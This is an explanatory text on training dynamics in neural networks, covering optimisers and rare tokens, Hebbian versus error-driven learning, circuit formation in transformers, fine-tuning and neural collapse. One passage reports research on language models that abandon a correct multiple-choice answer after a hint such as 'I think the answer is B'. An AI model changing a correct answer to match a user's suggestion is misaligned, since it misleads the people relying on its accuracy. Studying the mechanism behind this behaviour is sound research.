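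This matters most for rare words. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, whereas Adam made progress on all of them. They reproduced this failure in a network that recognises handwritten digits by adding about 10,000 new classes with five examples each, made by copying images and putting a barcode in a corner. Gradient descent learned the ten original digits but made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half the data.

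Their explanation is that rarer words have smaller average gradients. A larger step size can't make up for this, because it would make training unstable for the frequent words. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, which largely cancels the effect of frequency, though the researchers don't claim this is its only advantage. The relation between how often a model sees a word and how fast it learns the word therefore depends on the optimiser, so we can't infer a general law of practice from the number of exposures.

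Adam's correction also has a flaw, according to Kar. On most steps a rare token is absent, and its score receives a small push downwards. When the token does appear, it produces a large gradient, which immediately raises v and so shrinks the upward step that the token should have caused. During the next long absence v decays, and the small downward steps are divided by smaller and smaller numbers. In a simplified model with evenly spaced appearances and an optimiser similar to Adam, the token's probability settles below its true frequency. The shortfall depends on

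κ = (1 − β) / (qB)

where q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a training batch and β sets how slowly v forgets. At κ = 1 the model gives the token 77% of the probability it should have, and at κ = 10 only 3%. With β at 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for every token rarer than about one in 83,000. A batch a thousand times larger would lower that threshold a thousandfold, so the effect may be small in large training runs, and Kar's own experiments are small enough for an ordinary processor. In simulations with randomly spaced appearances, the shortfall at large κ was worse than the formula predicts.

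Under Adam, a sentence that the model already predicts well still contributes little to the direction of a training step, because each step combines many different examples and the optimiser rescales their combined gradient, not each example's share of it. Training also still lowers the weight behind a confident wrong prediction. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, moves every weight by a fixed amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. If it were applied to the three-token example alone, it would strengthen the weight to "spoon" by the same amount at every repeat, whether the probability was 0.33 or 0.99, which looks much more like a habit growing with use.

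Weight decay is a separate pull on the weights, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

Δw = η (tᵢ − pᵢ) xⱼ − γ w

Here γ is the strength of the decay. Decay pulls just as strongly on a weight in constant use as on an idle one, but the gradient counteracts it when shrinking the weight would increase the error. A weight that no longer receives any gradient fades. This resembles the "lose it" half of "use it or lose it", except that whether a weight lasts depends on its effect on the error rather than on how often it is used.

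Decay also means that a repeated pattern keeps adding to the weight. If γ is 0.05 in the three-token example, the weight to "spoon" settles at about 1.95 and the probability at 0.90. Each repeat then adds 0.097, and decay removes the same amount. Taken alone, the part of the change that comes from the error slightly strengthens the connection between two active units every time they are active together, as Hebb described.

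### When a Hebbian rule entrenches a mistake

McClelland uses the Hebbian tendency to strengthen wrong responses to explain some puzzling failures of human learning.

After brain surgery, the patient known as HM lost most of his ability to form new memories. He still learned that John F. Kennedy had been president and had been assassinated, yet several weeks of practice taught him none of the unfamiliar words in a laboratory task. The task showed him a definition and made him choose among eight words until he got the right one. McClelland suspected that each wrong choice strengthened HM's tendency to make it again, so the practice hindered learning the right answer as well as helping it.

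Experiments with other patients support this. Researchers gave patient KC crossword-style clues, such as "a talkative featherbrain" for "parakeet". Some clues already suggested a wrong answer to him. When he just studied the right answers to these clues once per session, he learned 67% of them. When he had to give his own answer before seeing the right one, he made no progress and mostly kept repeating his own answers.

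McClelland and his colleagues ran a similar test with VC, a severely amnesic man whose damage appeared to be confined to the region around the hippocampus. VC heard 20 unlikely but meaningful sentences, such as "Medicine cures hiccups", in full. For another 20, he first had to guess the ending. After eight presentations of each sentence, he completed 45% of those he had only heard and 15% of those he had guessed at, compared with 5% of new sentences. The difference between 15% and 5% was not statistically significant.

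Under the gradient update, guessing should have done no harm. When the right ending arrives, the update weakens the wrong guess, and it weakens confident guesses more. VC's result is hard to reconcile with this rule, though it doesn't prove that his guesses grew stronger. The right answer may have been gaining strength unnoticed while he kept giving the old one. Another study of amnesic patients found a much smaller effect, and healthy people rarely show it. McClelland's explanation is that a healthy hippocampus often retrieves the right answer in time, and the cortex then strengthens that answer instead of the wrong guess.

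Another case is the trouble some Japanese adults have hearing the difference between the English sounds /r/ and /l/. If both sounds evoke the same Japanese speech sound, Hebbian learning would strengthen that shared response each time they heard either one. McClelland and his colleagues therefore exaggerated the difference between "rock" and "lock", or "road" and "load", until listeners could hear it, and reduced the exaggeration as they improved. Nobody told the listeners whether their answers were right. All eight listeners improved after three sessions, while a group that trained on a fixed, more natural pair of sounds improved no more than people who had no training.

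The researchers then repeated the experiment, this time telling the listeners after each answer whether it was right. Both groups learned, and the group with the fixed sounds learned faster. A purely Hebbian rule can't explain this, because a tick or a cross on a screen doesn't change which response the sound evoked. McClelland concludes that Hebbian learning needs some form of control, such as a reward signal that multiplies the weight change or an added error-driven term. The results without feedback are equally hard to explain if people learn only from being corrected.

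Pretraining avoids this kind of entrenchment because the text supplies the target at every position, whatever the model would have guessed. The guess enters the update only as the pᵢ that gradient descent subtracts. Training on the model's own output as if it were the correct text removes this protection. When the target is always the model's most probable token, that token's weight grows at every step, whether or not the token is correct. If tokens are instead sampled from the model's probabilities, the target equals the prediction on average, so the expected change is zero.

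### Comparing rules with children's learning

McClelland's cases show that Hebbian learning contributes to some failures of learning. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, asked which mixture of Hebbian and error-driven learning best matches how children normally acquire concepts. They simulated a range of rules by varying how strongly the output fed back to the hidden layer and how much Hebbian or anti-Hebbian change they added. An anti-Hebbian rule weakens connections between units that are active together.

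The error-driven part of every mixture was contrastive Hebbian learning, which has much the same form as O'Reilly's rule. The network processes each input twice, once with its own output and once with the output fixed at the correct values, and learns from the difference in activity. As the feedback weakens toward zero, this rule approaches the ordinary gradient update. The same space contains a version of predictive coding, in which feedback from higher layers cancels the activity those layers predict.

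The networks had 32 hidden units and learned 15 properties of eight things: a pine, an oak, a rose, a daisy, a robin, a canary, a sunfish and a salmon. Cao and colleagues looked in each simulation for three patterns seen in children. Children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as that between plants and animals, before fine ones. Their knowledge sometimes reorganises abruptly. They also hold false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, that nothing in their experience could have taught them directly.

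Rules across a large part of the space of learning rules reached perfect performance, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them. The childlike patterns appeared in a smaller region around gradient descent, which also included contrastive Hebbian learning and modest amounts of the other ingredients. Strongly Hebbian networks learned fast but no longer showed these patterns, and their hidden representations no longer separated plants from animals or trees from flowers. A network trained by gradient descent could also generalise sensibly. After learning that an oak has some new property, it extended the property first to everything and later mainly to similar things.

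The inputs put Hebbian learning at a disadvantage. A single active input unit represented each thing, so a robin looked no more like a canary than like an oak, and only the properties to be learned showed which things belonged together. Cao and colleagues chose this deliberately so that any grouping in the hidden layer had to come from the errors. But a child can see that a robin resembles a canary, and the researchers acknowledge that a Hebbian network might also learn broad categories first if its inputs contained the hierarchy. They also did not test a purely Hebbian network, since every simulation included the error-driven part. Their result limits the Hebbian share of learning in this task but allows a modest one.

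### Why gradient descent can look Hebbian

Gradient descent and Hebbian learning make very different predictions about mistakes. But Koplow and colleagues show that near the end of training, it may not be easy to tell them apart by watching the weights change, because weight decay makes the two kinds of change point in the same direction.

The argument needs only a few steps. Call the change that comes from the error the learning signal, g. With weight decay, the full change is

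Δw = g − γ w

Near the end of training the weights have almost stopped drifting, so the average full change is close to zero and the average learning signal must be close to γw. Now take a connection with input x and output y = wx. The Hebbian change would be yx = wx². Multiplying the two gives

g × (Hebbian change) ≈ γ w² x²

which can't be negative. For a whole layer, with a matrix of weights W, a list of inputs x and outputs y = Wx, the researchers multiply the two changes for every weight and add up the products. The sum is γ times the average squared length of y, which is positive unless all the outputs are zero. The learning signal and the Hebbian rule therefore agree in their average direction, whatever produced the signal.

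Hebbian growth makes weights larger, and decay makes them smaller. If the weights hold steady while decay keeps shrinking them, the learning signal must be enlarging them by the same amount, since nothing else changes them. In the three-token example with decay, the signal was +0.097 for "spoon" and −0.049 each for "stick" and "pencil". A Hebbian rule that uses the scores as activities would give +1.95, −0.97 and −0.97, the same pattern at 20 times the size.

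In this example, the match between the Hebbian rule and the signal also depends heavily on how we define activity. Scores can be negative, and so can the totals that Koplow and colleagues use for their outputs, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. If we used the probabilities as activities instead, the Hebbian rule would strengthen all three weights and match the signal less closely.

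The researchers measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes have the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units to sort small photographs into ten categories. In an example update from the end of training with strong weight decay, the cosine between the learning signal and the Hebbian change was 0.93, compared with 0.05 in an example without decay. With decay, some of the resemblance was already visible after one pass through the data.

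Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose a weight should be 1, its input is 1, and random disturbances push the weight to 1.5 or 0.5 equally often. At 1.5, the error-driven correction is −0.5 and the Hebbian change would be +1.5, so their product is −0.75. At 0.5, both are +0.5, so their product is +0.25. The average is −0.25, so the learning signal looks anti-Hebbian. The average is negative because the Hebbian change is larger when the weight is too big and the correction has to shrink it.

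In general, the average product falls as the variance of the noise, σ², increases, and rises as the decay, γ, increases. The two effects cancel where γ is proportional to σ², so noise with twice the standard deviation needs four times the decay to balance it. Simulations of a small network that learned to copy another network's outputs showed this curved boundary where the effects cancel.

One experiment used a rule that produces no learning. A fixed network with random weights turned each input into a random set of weight changes. The program then added or subtracted these changes, depending on which moved the overall size of the trained network's weights towards a target. The table gives the average cosine at the end of training for two kinds of small network on the copying task.

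| Network and rule | No decay | Decay 0.0005 | Decay 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, gradient descent | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Simple network, Adam | −0.02 | 0.66 | weights collapsed to zero |
| Simple network, random rule | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer, gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, Adam | −0.02 | 0.99 | weights collapsed to zero |
| Transformer, random rule | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

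With strong decay, the random rule in the simple network looked almost as Hebbian as gradient descent. We therefore can't infer from a Hebbian-looking learning signal what mechanism produced it, or even that the network is learning. The rule was only partly random, because it also pushed the size of the weights towards a target. Without some such push, decay would have shrunk the weights to nothing. In the transformer, the rule's Hebbian alignment was slight, so the mathematics guarantees the direction of the effect but not that it will be large enough to notice.

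Gradient descent can change individual weights in ways that look Hebbian, but Hebbian learning cannot replace it. When the researchers trained the same photograph-sorting network with Oja's rule, a stabilised form of Hebbian learning, the network performed poorly and its weight changes did not line up with the gradient.

Koplow and colleagues suggest that a learning signal in the brain would be fast and electrical, while the counterpart of weight decay would be slow and biochemical, such as the gradual shrinkage of synapses. An experiment on potentiation might therefore capture only the fast part, which can look Hebbian.

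It is unknown whether any of this applies to large language models. *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners*, an earlier presentation of the work by Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, describes the networks as small enough to train on a single graphics processor. The effect of decay persisted in one layer of simple networks with up to 50 million weights. But as the researchers enlarged their models and changed the optimisers, some or all of the layers often became strongly anti-Hebbian even with heavy decay. The researchers have no theory of why, though they suspect that these networks had not settled enough for the argument to apply. In much larger networks, the noise effect was hard to reproduce outside the last few layers. In the copying task, the networks that did best on new examples generally had a learning signal that was neither Hebbian nor anti-Hebbian on average.

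## How pathways grow and compete during training

In the single-layer example, the first repeat changed the weight to "spoon" most, and each later repeat changed it less. A pathway through two layers grows slowly at first, then speeds up and levels off. That is closer to the popular picture of a path that gets easier to follow with use, but the growth still depends on the error.

### Growth through two layers

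In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how pathways grow in deep linear networks, whose units simply output weighted sums of their inputs. Such a network can't compute anything a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently because the effect of each weight depends on the weights in the other layers.

In the smallest case, an input of 1 passes through a weight a to a hidden unit and then through a weight b to the output. The pathway's strength is m = ab, and the correct output is s. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

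da/dt = b(s − m)  and  db/dt = a(s − m)

where t is training time. Each rate is the error times the other weight. The error reaches a only through b, and the activity that b receives is a. The strength of the whole pathway therefore changes at the rate

dm/dt = b(da/dt) + a(db/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − m)

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so a² and b² are both m, and

dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

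The factor m keeps growth slow at first, because each weight in a weak pathway passes on little of the signal that changes the other. The factor s − m stops growth when the output is right. Growth is fastest when m is half of s, at a rate of s²/2, so doubling the strength of a relation quadruples the maximum growth rate of its pathway.

Solving the equation gives the time that a pathway needs to get from a starting strength m₀ to half its target:

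t = ln((s − m₀)/m₀) / 2s

When learning starts from 0.001, a relation of strength 2 is half learned at time ln(1999)/4, or about 1.9, and a relation of strength 1 is half learned at time ln(999)/2, or about 3.5. The last column of the table shows a single weight w that starts at zero and changes at the rate s − w.

| Training time | Two layers, target 2 | Two layers, target 1 | One layer, target 1 |
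|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The pathway with target 1 gains about 0.04 between times 1 and 2 and about 0.46 between times 3 and 4 from the same amount of training. After time 6, it has less than 0.01 left to gain. In a language model, the probability of the correct token never quite reaches 1, so growth slows without stopping completely.

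In a larger network, s measures how strongly a pattern of inputs goes with a pattern of outputs across the data. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of their properties than the distinction between birds and fish, so it has a larger s and the network learns it first. This explains why the networks that Cao and colleagues trained by gradient descent learned broad distinctions before fine ones, as children do. The explanation depends on the network being deep, because in a single layer every relation is half learned at the same time, about 0.69, whatever its strength.

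If a relation appears in a fraction f of the examples and the other examples don't affect its pathway, the pathway grows at an average rate of 2fm(s − m). Halving the relation's frequency therefore doubles the time its pathway takes to reach a given strength but doesn't change its final strength.

While m is tiny, the pathway grows at a rate of almost exactly 2sm, in proportion to its current strength, as under the simplest Hebbian rule. A researcher who saw only this early phase could easily mistake it for Hebbian learning. But the pathway stops growing because its output is correct, whereas Oja's rule and synaptic scaling limit a synapse's strength whether or not the cell's response is correct.

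Relations also compete for hidden units. If a linear network has fewer hidden units than there are relations to learn, only the strongest relations remain at the end of training. Saxe and colleagues' formula described simulations of linear networks and one kind of nonlinear network reasonably well, but they warn that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

### The race between pathways

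Often several pathways could remove the same error. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied which of them grows. It used linear networks with gates, which are switches that the researchers set for each input to open some connections and close others. Gates let a network compute functions that a purely linear one can't.

A simplified two-layer example shows how pathways compete. Suppose two equally common tasks both need an output of 1. Pathway A is open during both tasks, B only during the first and C only during the second, and all three start at 0.001. In the first task the output is A + B, so both pathways respond to the same error. But A also learns from the second task, so it grows twice as fast as B relative to its size. By the time A has grown a hundredfold, B has grown tenfold. When the error is gone, A is 0.97 and B is 0.03.

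A and B were both active in every example of the first task, but B stays at 0.03 because A has left no error for it to correct. A outgrows B because it is used in two tasks, but use matters only through the errors that those tasks supply.

The result also depends on small initial weights. If all three pathways start at 0.2, A ends at only 0.64 and B at 0.36. The output starts at 0.4, so less growth remains for the faster pathway to pull ahead.

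In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues gave a network seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs, giving 49 possible routes. They trained each input group with only four output groups, or 28 routes. Each connection at the edges of the network served four routes, while the middle layer served all 28 and learned faster. The network came to represent the same item in the same way whichever input group it arrived on. It then gave correct outputs on the 21 routes it had not been trained on, because it had learned to map each input group to the shared representation and that representation to each output group.

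They repeated the test with photographs and handwritten digits. They made many related tasks by changing the inputs and the correct outputs, for example by rotating the images and permuting the labels. Forty changes to the inputs and forty to the outputs gave 1,600 tasks with the photographs, and a hundred of each gave 10,000 with the digits. The networks always did well on the combinations they had trained on, and they did nearly as well on the others once training covered about 40% of the total. According to the theory, training on fewer combinations makes the shared pathway's speed advantage too small for it to win reliably.

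Networks with large initial weights learned the trained combinations but failed on combinations they had not been trained on. Their random connections already supplied enough features to fit the training tasks, so the internal representations barely changed, and each input group kept its own representation.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers chose the gates in advance, while an ordinary network has to learn which of its units should respond to which input. The gated network's learning curve closely followed that of an ordinary network on exclusive-or, a small standard problem, but it is still a hypothesis that pathways race this way in language models.

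### How circuits replace one another

Researchers who study transformers usually speak of circuits. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) defines a circuit as the sparse part of a model's computation that matters most for its behaviour on a task. Many circuits consist largely of attention heads. An attention step contains several heads, and each draws information from earlier tokens in its own pattern.

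The best-known example is the induction circuit. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text and "Ada" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace". A head in one layer adds information about the previous token to each token. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this information to find what followed "Ada" last time. Neither head is useful for this without the other, much as a is useless without b in the two-layer pathway. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly in small language models, at a visible bump in the loss curve.

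Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten stages of training in each of three larger models, each using about a billion parameters at a time. Induction appeared within roughly the first 2% of training, but the heads that performed it at first and those that performed it at the end overlapped by only about a third. In one model, new heads began performing induction and none stopped. In the other two, strong early heads lost the induction pattern. The strongest early head in one of these, OLMoE, attended to the relevant token 165 times as strongly as to others early in training, but only three times as strongly by the end.

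Repeated sequences are common in ordinary text, so these heads are very unlikely to have faded from disuse. Xu also set their outputs to zero to test whether they had stopped contributing. In the model Pythia, this lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points at the early stage but made almost no difference at the end. In OLMoE, it still lowered accuracy by 4 points at the end, because some of the heads had taken over another step of the same circuit, finding the earlier occurrence of the current token. The test sequences were random tokens, so the figures may not apply to real text.

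Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, followed in detail how one strategy replaced another. Their two-layer transformers saw two handwritten characters, each with a label, and had to label a third. One of the first two was always the same kind of character as the third, and each kind kept its label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the label of the matching character, or use its weights to recall which of the two labels belonged to the third. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels so that the strategies gave different answers.

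Copying appeared first and dominated until recall replaced it, even though copying remained a valid way to solve the task. The two strategies shared the second layer. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, so the switch from copying to recall must have happened in the first layer.

The sharing also helped copying to form. On data that only copying could solve, networks trained from scratch learned very slowly, while networks given the second layer of a network that had ended up using recall learned quickly. A pathway can therefore help a competitor grow, so describing training as a simple race between pathways is incomplete.

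Singh and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a small mathematical model. Copying is faster to learn but can't remove all the loss, and the remaining loss keeps driving the growth of recall. Based on the model, they ran an experiment in which the matching character was identical to the one to be labelled, instead of just the same kind of character, as it had been before. This put copying at less of a disadvantage, and it persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in transformers with 12 layers.

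Grokking is an older example of competition between circuits. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) traces it to Power and colleagues, who found in 2022 that small transformers can memorise their training examples and only much later start to solve new ones. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a general method for modular arithmetic, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, forms gradually during the apparent standstill, although the change looks sudden. Early growth is also easy to miss in the growth equation, where the pathway with target 1 grows about fiftyfold before it reaches 5% of its target.

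A common explanation is that weight decay favours the general circuit because it achieves the same loss with smaller weights. Newer results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew throughout. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), the general method survived when the researchers switched off weight decay after grokking, though weight decay had been compressing the network's encoding of it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examined the timing and found that the circuit for modular addition became concentrated during the delay and barely changed afterwards.

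Continued training can also undo the improvement. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned to solve new examples and then lost the ability after very long training on the same data without weight decay. This suggests that training does not simply strengthen whatever the network uses, since that should have made the successful circuit more secure.

### What fine-tuning changes

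Fine-tuning begins with pathways that already have some strength, and in the growth equation, initial strength matters a great deal. Suppose an existing pathway starts at 0.1 and a new one at 0.001, and both respond to the same error at the same rate. The ratio between them stays at 100 to 1, so the existing pathway eventually supplies 99% of the output. This suggests that fine-tuning should mostly strengthen pathways that already do roughly the right thing and build new ones only where none exist.

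*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) studied a task with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Fine-tuning strengthened the existing components and led others to take on the same role, but produced no new mechanism. It also strengthened attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that such findings come from tasks the model could already do. When the model started out poor at the task, new circuits emerged, and the connections between components changed more than the components themselves.

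Reinforcement learning also appears to build on what the model has already learned. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), it amplifies strategies from the model's pretraining data and can teach the model to use different strategies for different problems. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning on examples and, separately, reinforcement learning to train the same model to answer scientific questions. Fine-tuning taught the task faster but disrupted more of the model's existing circuits.

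A behaviour can also grow stronger while the attention heads behind it hardly change. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of heads.

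These heads existed before fine-tuning. Most of the pretrained models already followed hints in plain text, but they could barely answer questions in chat format. Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, made it follow hints in chats about as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning had connected an existing circuit to a new kind of input. In plain text, most of the models followed hints less after full fine-tuning than before.

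To test whether the heads themselves had changed, the researchers copied the heads' main weights from the pretrained model back into the fine-tuned one. The tendency to follow hints stayed about the same. A final stage of reinforcement learning then made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, swapping the attention patterns of six earlier layers between the versions before and after this stage transferred 61–73% of the difference, so much of the change was in what the heads received from earlier layers. The circuit had only a modest role in free-form answers, so the result may not extend far beyond multiple choice.

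### Shared weights and compensation

Pathways can share weights, because a single weight usually takes part in many computations. Singh and colleagues trained small transformers that learned labels for 12,800 kinds of character with only eight heads in the second layer. They suspect that these associations overlap within the heads. At each training step, a shared weight changes by the sum of the changes from all the examples, so strengthening one association can weaken another that uses the same weight. The hint-following heads are a milder case of sharing, because they handle four different kinds of hint.

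We also can't measure a pathway's strength just by removing it, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured the correct name's lead over the wrong name in the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. They then removed just enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to reduce this lead by 0.5 points if the rest of the model didn't compensate. In a model with 410 million parameters, the lead rose by 0.05 points. In one with 12 billion, it fell by about 0.38. A researcher who looked only at the small model's output might have concluded that the heads did nothing.

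Much of the compensation in the small model came from heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict. After the damage, these heads had less of a signal to suppress, so they subtracted less. In the undamaged small model, this suppression amounted to about 25% of the correct name's lead, compared with 5% in the large one, so the large model could recover less this way.

Other components look like true backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that become important only after the main circuit is removed. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the main circuit and also prevented these heads from adjusting.

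Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backup components switch on when a signal is removed. In four models that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. The contribution of most components changed in a straight line with the signal, whereas a backup that switched on would contribute nothing extra until the signal fell below some level. The lines also predicted the results at signal strengths not used to fit them. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it in this linear way, and they did so already in the intact model. Removing the signal removed that opposition. Some of these components began to support the correct answer once the signal was weak enough, so a head that seems to be a dormant backup could have been opposing the signal all along.

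Training can therefore strengthen a pathway while an opposing part of the model cancels some of the effect. The model's behaviour then understates how much the pathway has grown, and testing the model with the pathway removed may understate it even more.

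## Why representations form clusters

People who say that representations "clump together" may mean any of three things. Different inputs can have similar representations, as when a model encodes "The cat sat on the" and "The dog lay on the" as nearly the same list of numbers. Features, the properties that a model encodes, can form related groups, such as the features for different programming languages. Units that respond to similar things can lie next to each other, as many neurons do in the brain.

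There is good evidence that training leads networks to cluster their inputs, although the clusters don't always group inputs by meaning or last. There is also some evidence that features form groups. The units in an ordinary transformer have no location, so they can't be neighbours in the way that neurons in the brain are.

### Collapse onto labels

The tightest clusters appear in networks that sort images into categories. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 such networks, using three designs and seven sets of images. They continued long after the networks had labelled almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the probability of the right label can always move closer to 1. Four things happened in the last layer before the output, which together they call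 neural collapse:

1. The representations of all training images with the same label converged on their average.
2. The averages for the different labels moved to equal distances from their common centre and to equal angles from one another.
3. The output weights for each label came to point in the same direction as that label's average.
4. The network came to choose whichever label had the nearest average.

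The size of the angle follows from simple arithmetic. Put the centre at zero and give each of the C averages a length of 1. The averages add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. Multiplied out, that square contains C terms equal to 1 and C(C − 1) terms equal to the cosine of the angle between two averages:

C + C(C − 1) cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

With three labels, the averages form a triangle with 120 degrees between them. With ten labels, every angle is about 96 degrees.

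The clusters can be explained with a simplified model in which gradient descent can place the representation of each training image anywhere, while weight decay limits its length. The loss for an image then depends only on its representation and its label, so all pictures of dogs have the same best position. If all labels are equally common, they are also interchangeable, and the best arrangement places their clusters equally far apart.

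The arrangement of the clusters therefore doesn't reflect what the classes mean. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that in a collapsed network, cars are as far from trucks as from dogs.

During the collapse, the networks also got better at labelling new images and became harder to fool with slightly altered ones. Papyan and colleagues suggest that the collapse brings these benefits. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a network in which the representations of training images collapsed but those of test images did not. So the clusters are tight partly because the network trained on those particular images.

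### Contexts that share possible continuations

A language model also chooses among labels, because every token in its vocabulary is a possible answer. But Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions for neural collapse, and language breaks all of them:

- There should be at most one more label than there are numbers in a representation, because there isn't room for more equally separated points. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than this allows.
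- All labels should be equally common, whereas some words are vastly more common than others.
- Similar inputs should have the same label. More than half the passages in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, begin with "Once upon a time", and only three quarters of those continue with a comma. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would have an average loss of at least 0.56 at that point.
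- Training should continue until the loss is close to zero, but most language models pass through their data only a few times.

The variety of possible next tokens produces clusters of its own. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out which contexts end up with similar representations if training continues for long enough. The answer depends on which tokens can follow a context, and not on how often each one does. The probabilities in this example are invented:

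| Context | "spoon" | "stick" | "finger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stirred her tea with a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| He stirred the paint with a | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| He drew in the sand with a | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The paint and sand sentences have the most similar next-token probabilities, since "stick" follows both nine times out of ten. But the theory groups the tea sentence with the paint sentence, because the same two tokens can follow both. The researchers propose an approximation that compares only which tokens can follow each sentence. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, it gives a cosine similarity of 1 for tea and paint and about 0.5 for paint and sand.

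This happens because of the zeros in the table. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so training can always lower the loss a little by pushing the scores of the impossible tokens further below the others. That gap grows without limit, while the gap between "spoon" and "stick" settles at ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for the tea and at −2.2 for the paint.

Suppose the tea representation is (k, 1) and the paint representation is (k, −1), where k is the part that rules out the impossible tokens. The cosine between them is (k² − 1)/(k² + 1), which is 0 when k is 1, 0.8 when k is 3 and 0.98 when k is 10. As k grows, the two representations point in more similar directions, but their second numbers still differ, so the model can still give "spoon" a higher probability for the tea.

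To test the theory, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on simplified stories with 104 different tokens and about 400 different contexts, until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. The similarities between its representations closely resembled those they had calculated from the text alone. Large models don't get this close to the minimum. The theory also assumes that representations have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but in real models they have fewer. The theory is therefore better at explaining why contexts with shared continuations move together than at predicting the exact angles between their representations.

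The tea and paint sentences don't have to occur together for this to happen. When "spoon" or "stick" comes next, the error passes back through the same output weights for both sentences and pushes their representations in similar directions. The Hebbian network McClelland describes groups inputs that already look alike, whereas here the grouping comes from what follows the inputs.

Larger categories can arise in the same way. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, used sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", each completed with a plant or an animal that has the stated property. The data never stated which words were plants and which were animals, but their representations formed separate clusters.

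The researchers broke the table of possible continuations down into its main patterns. The strongest separated plants from animals, and the next separated dogs and cats from trout and eagles. Combining several patterns picked out increasingly narrow groups, such as animals, then mammals, then felines. Stronger patterns appeared earlier in training, similar to how the deep linear networks learned broad distinctions first.

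### Whether language models should collapse

Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories for up to ten passes and looked for neural collapse in them. They grouped contexts by the token that followed and measured how closely the groups matched the four parts of neural collapse. They also trained 21 copies of one small model, changing only the order of the training data. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in these copies' loss on new text each measure accounted for.

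| Measure | Change with size and training | Share of variation in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within each group | falls | 19% |
| Equal distance of averages from the centre | improves somewhat | 3% |
| Equal angles between averages | overlap falls on average but becomes less even | 22% |
| Even spread of averages over a sphere | improves | 49% |
| Match between averages and output weights | no consistent change | 32% |
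| Agreement with choosing the nearest average | improves | 49% |

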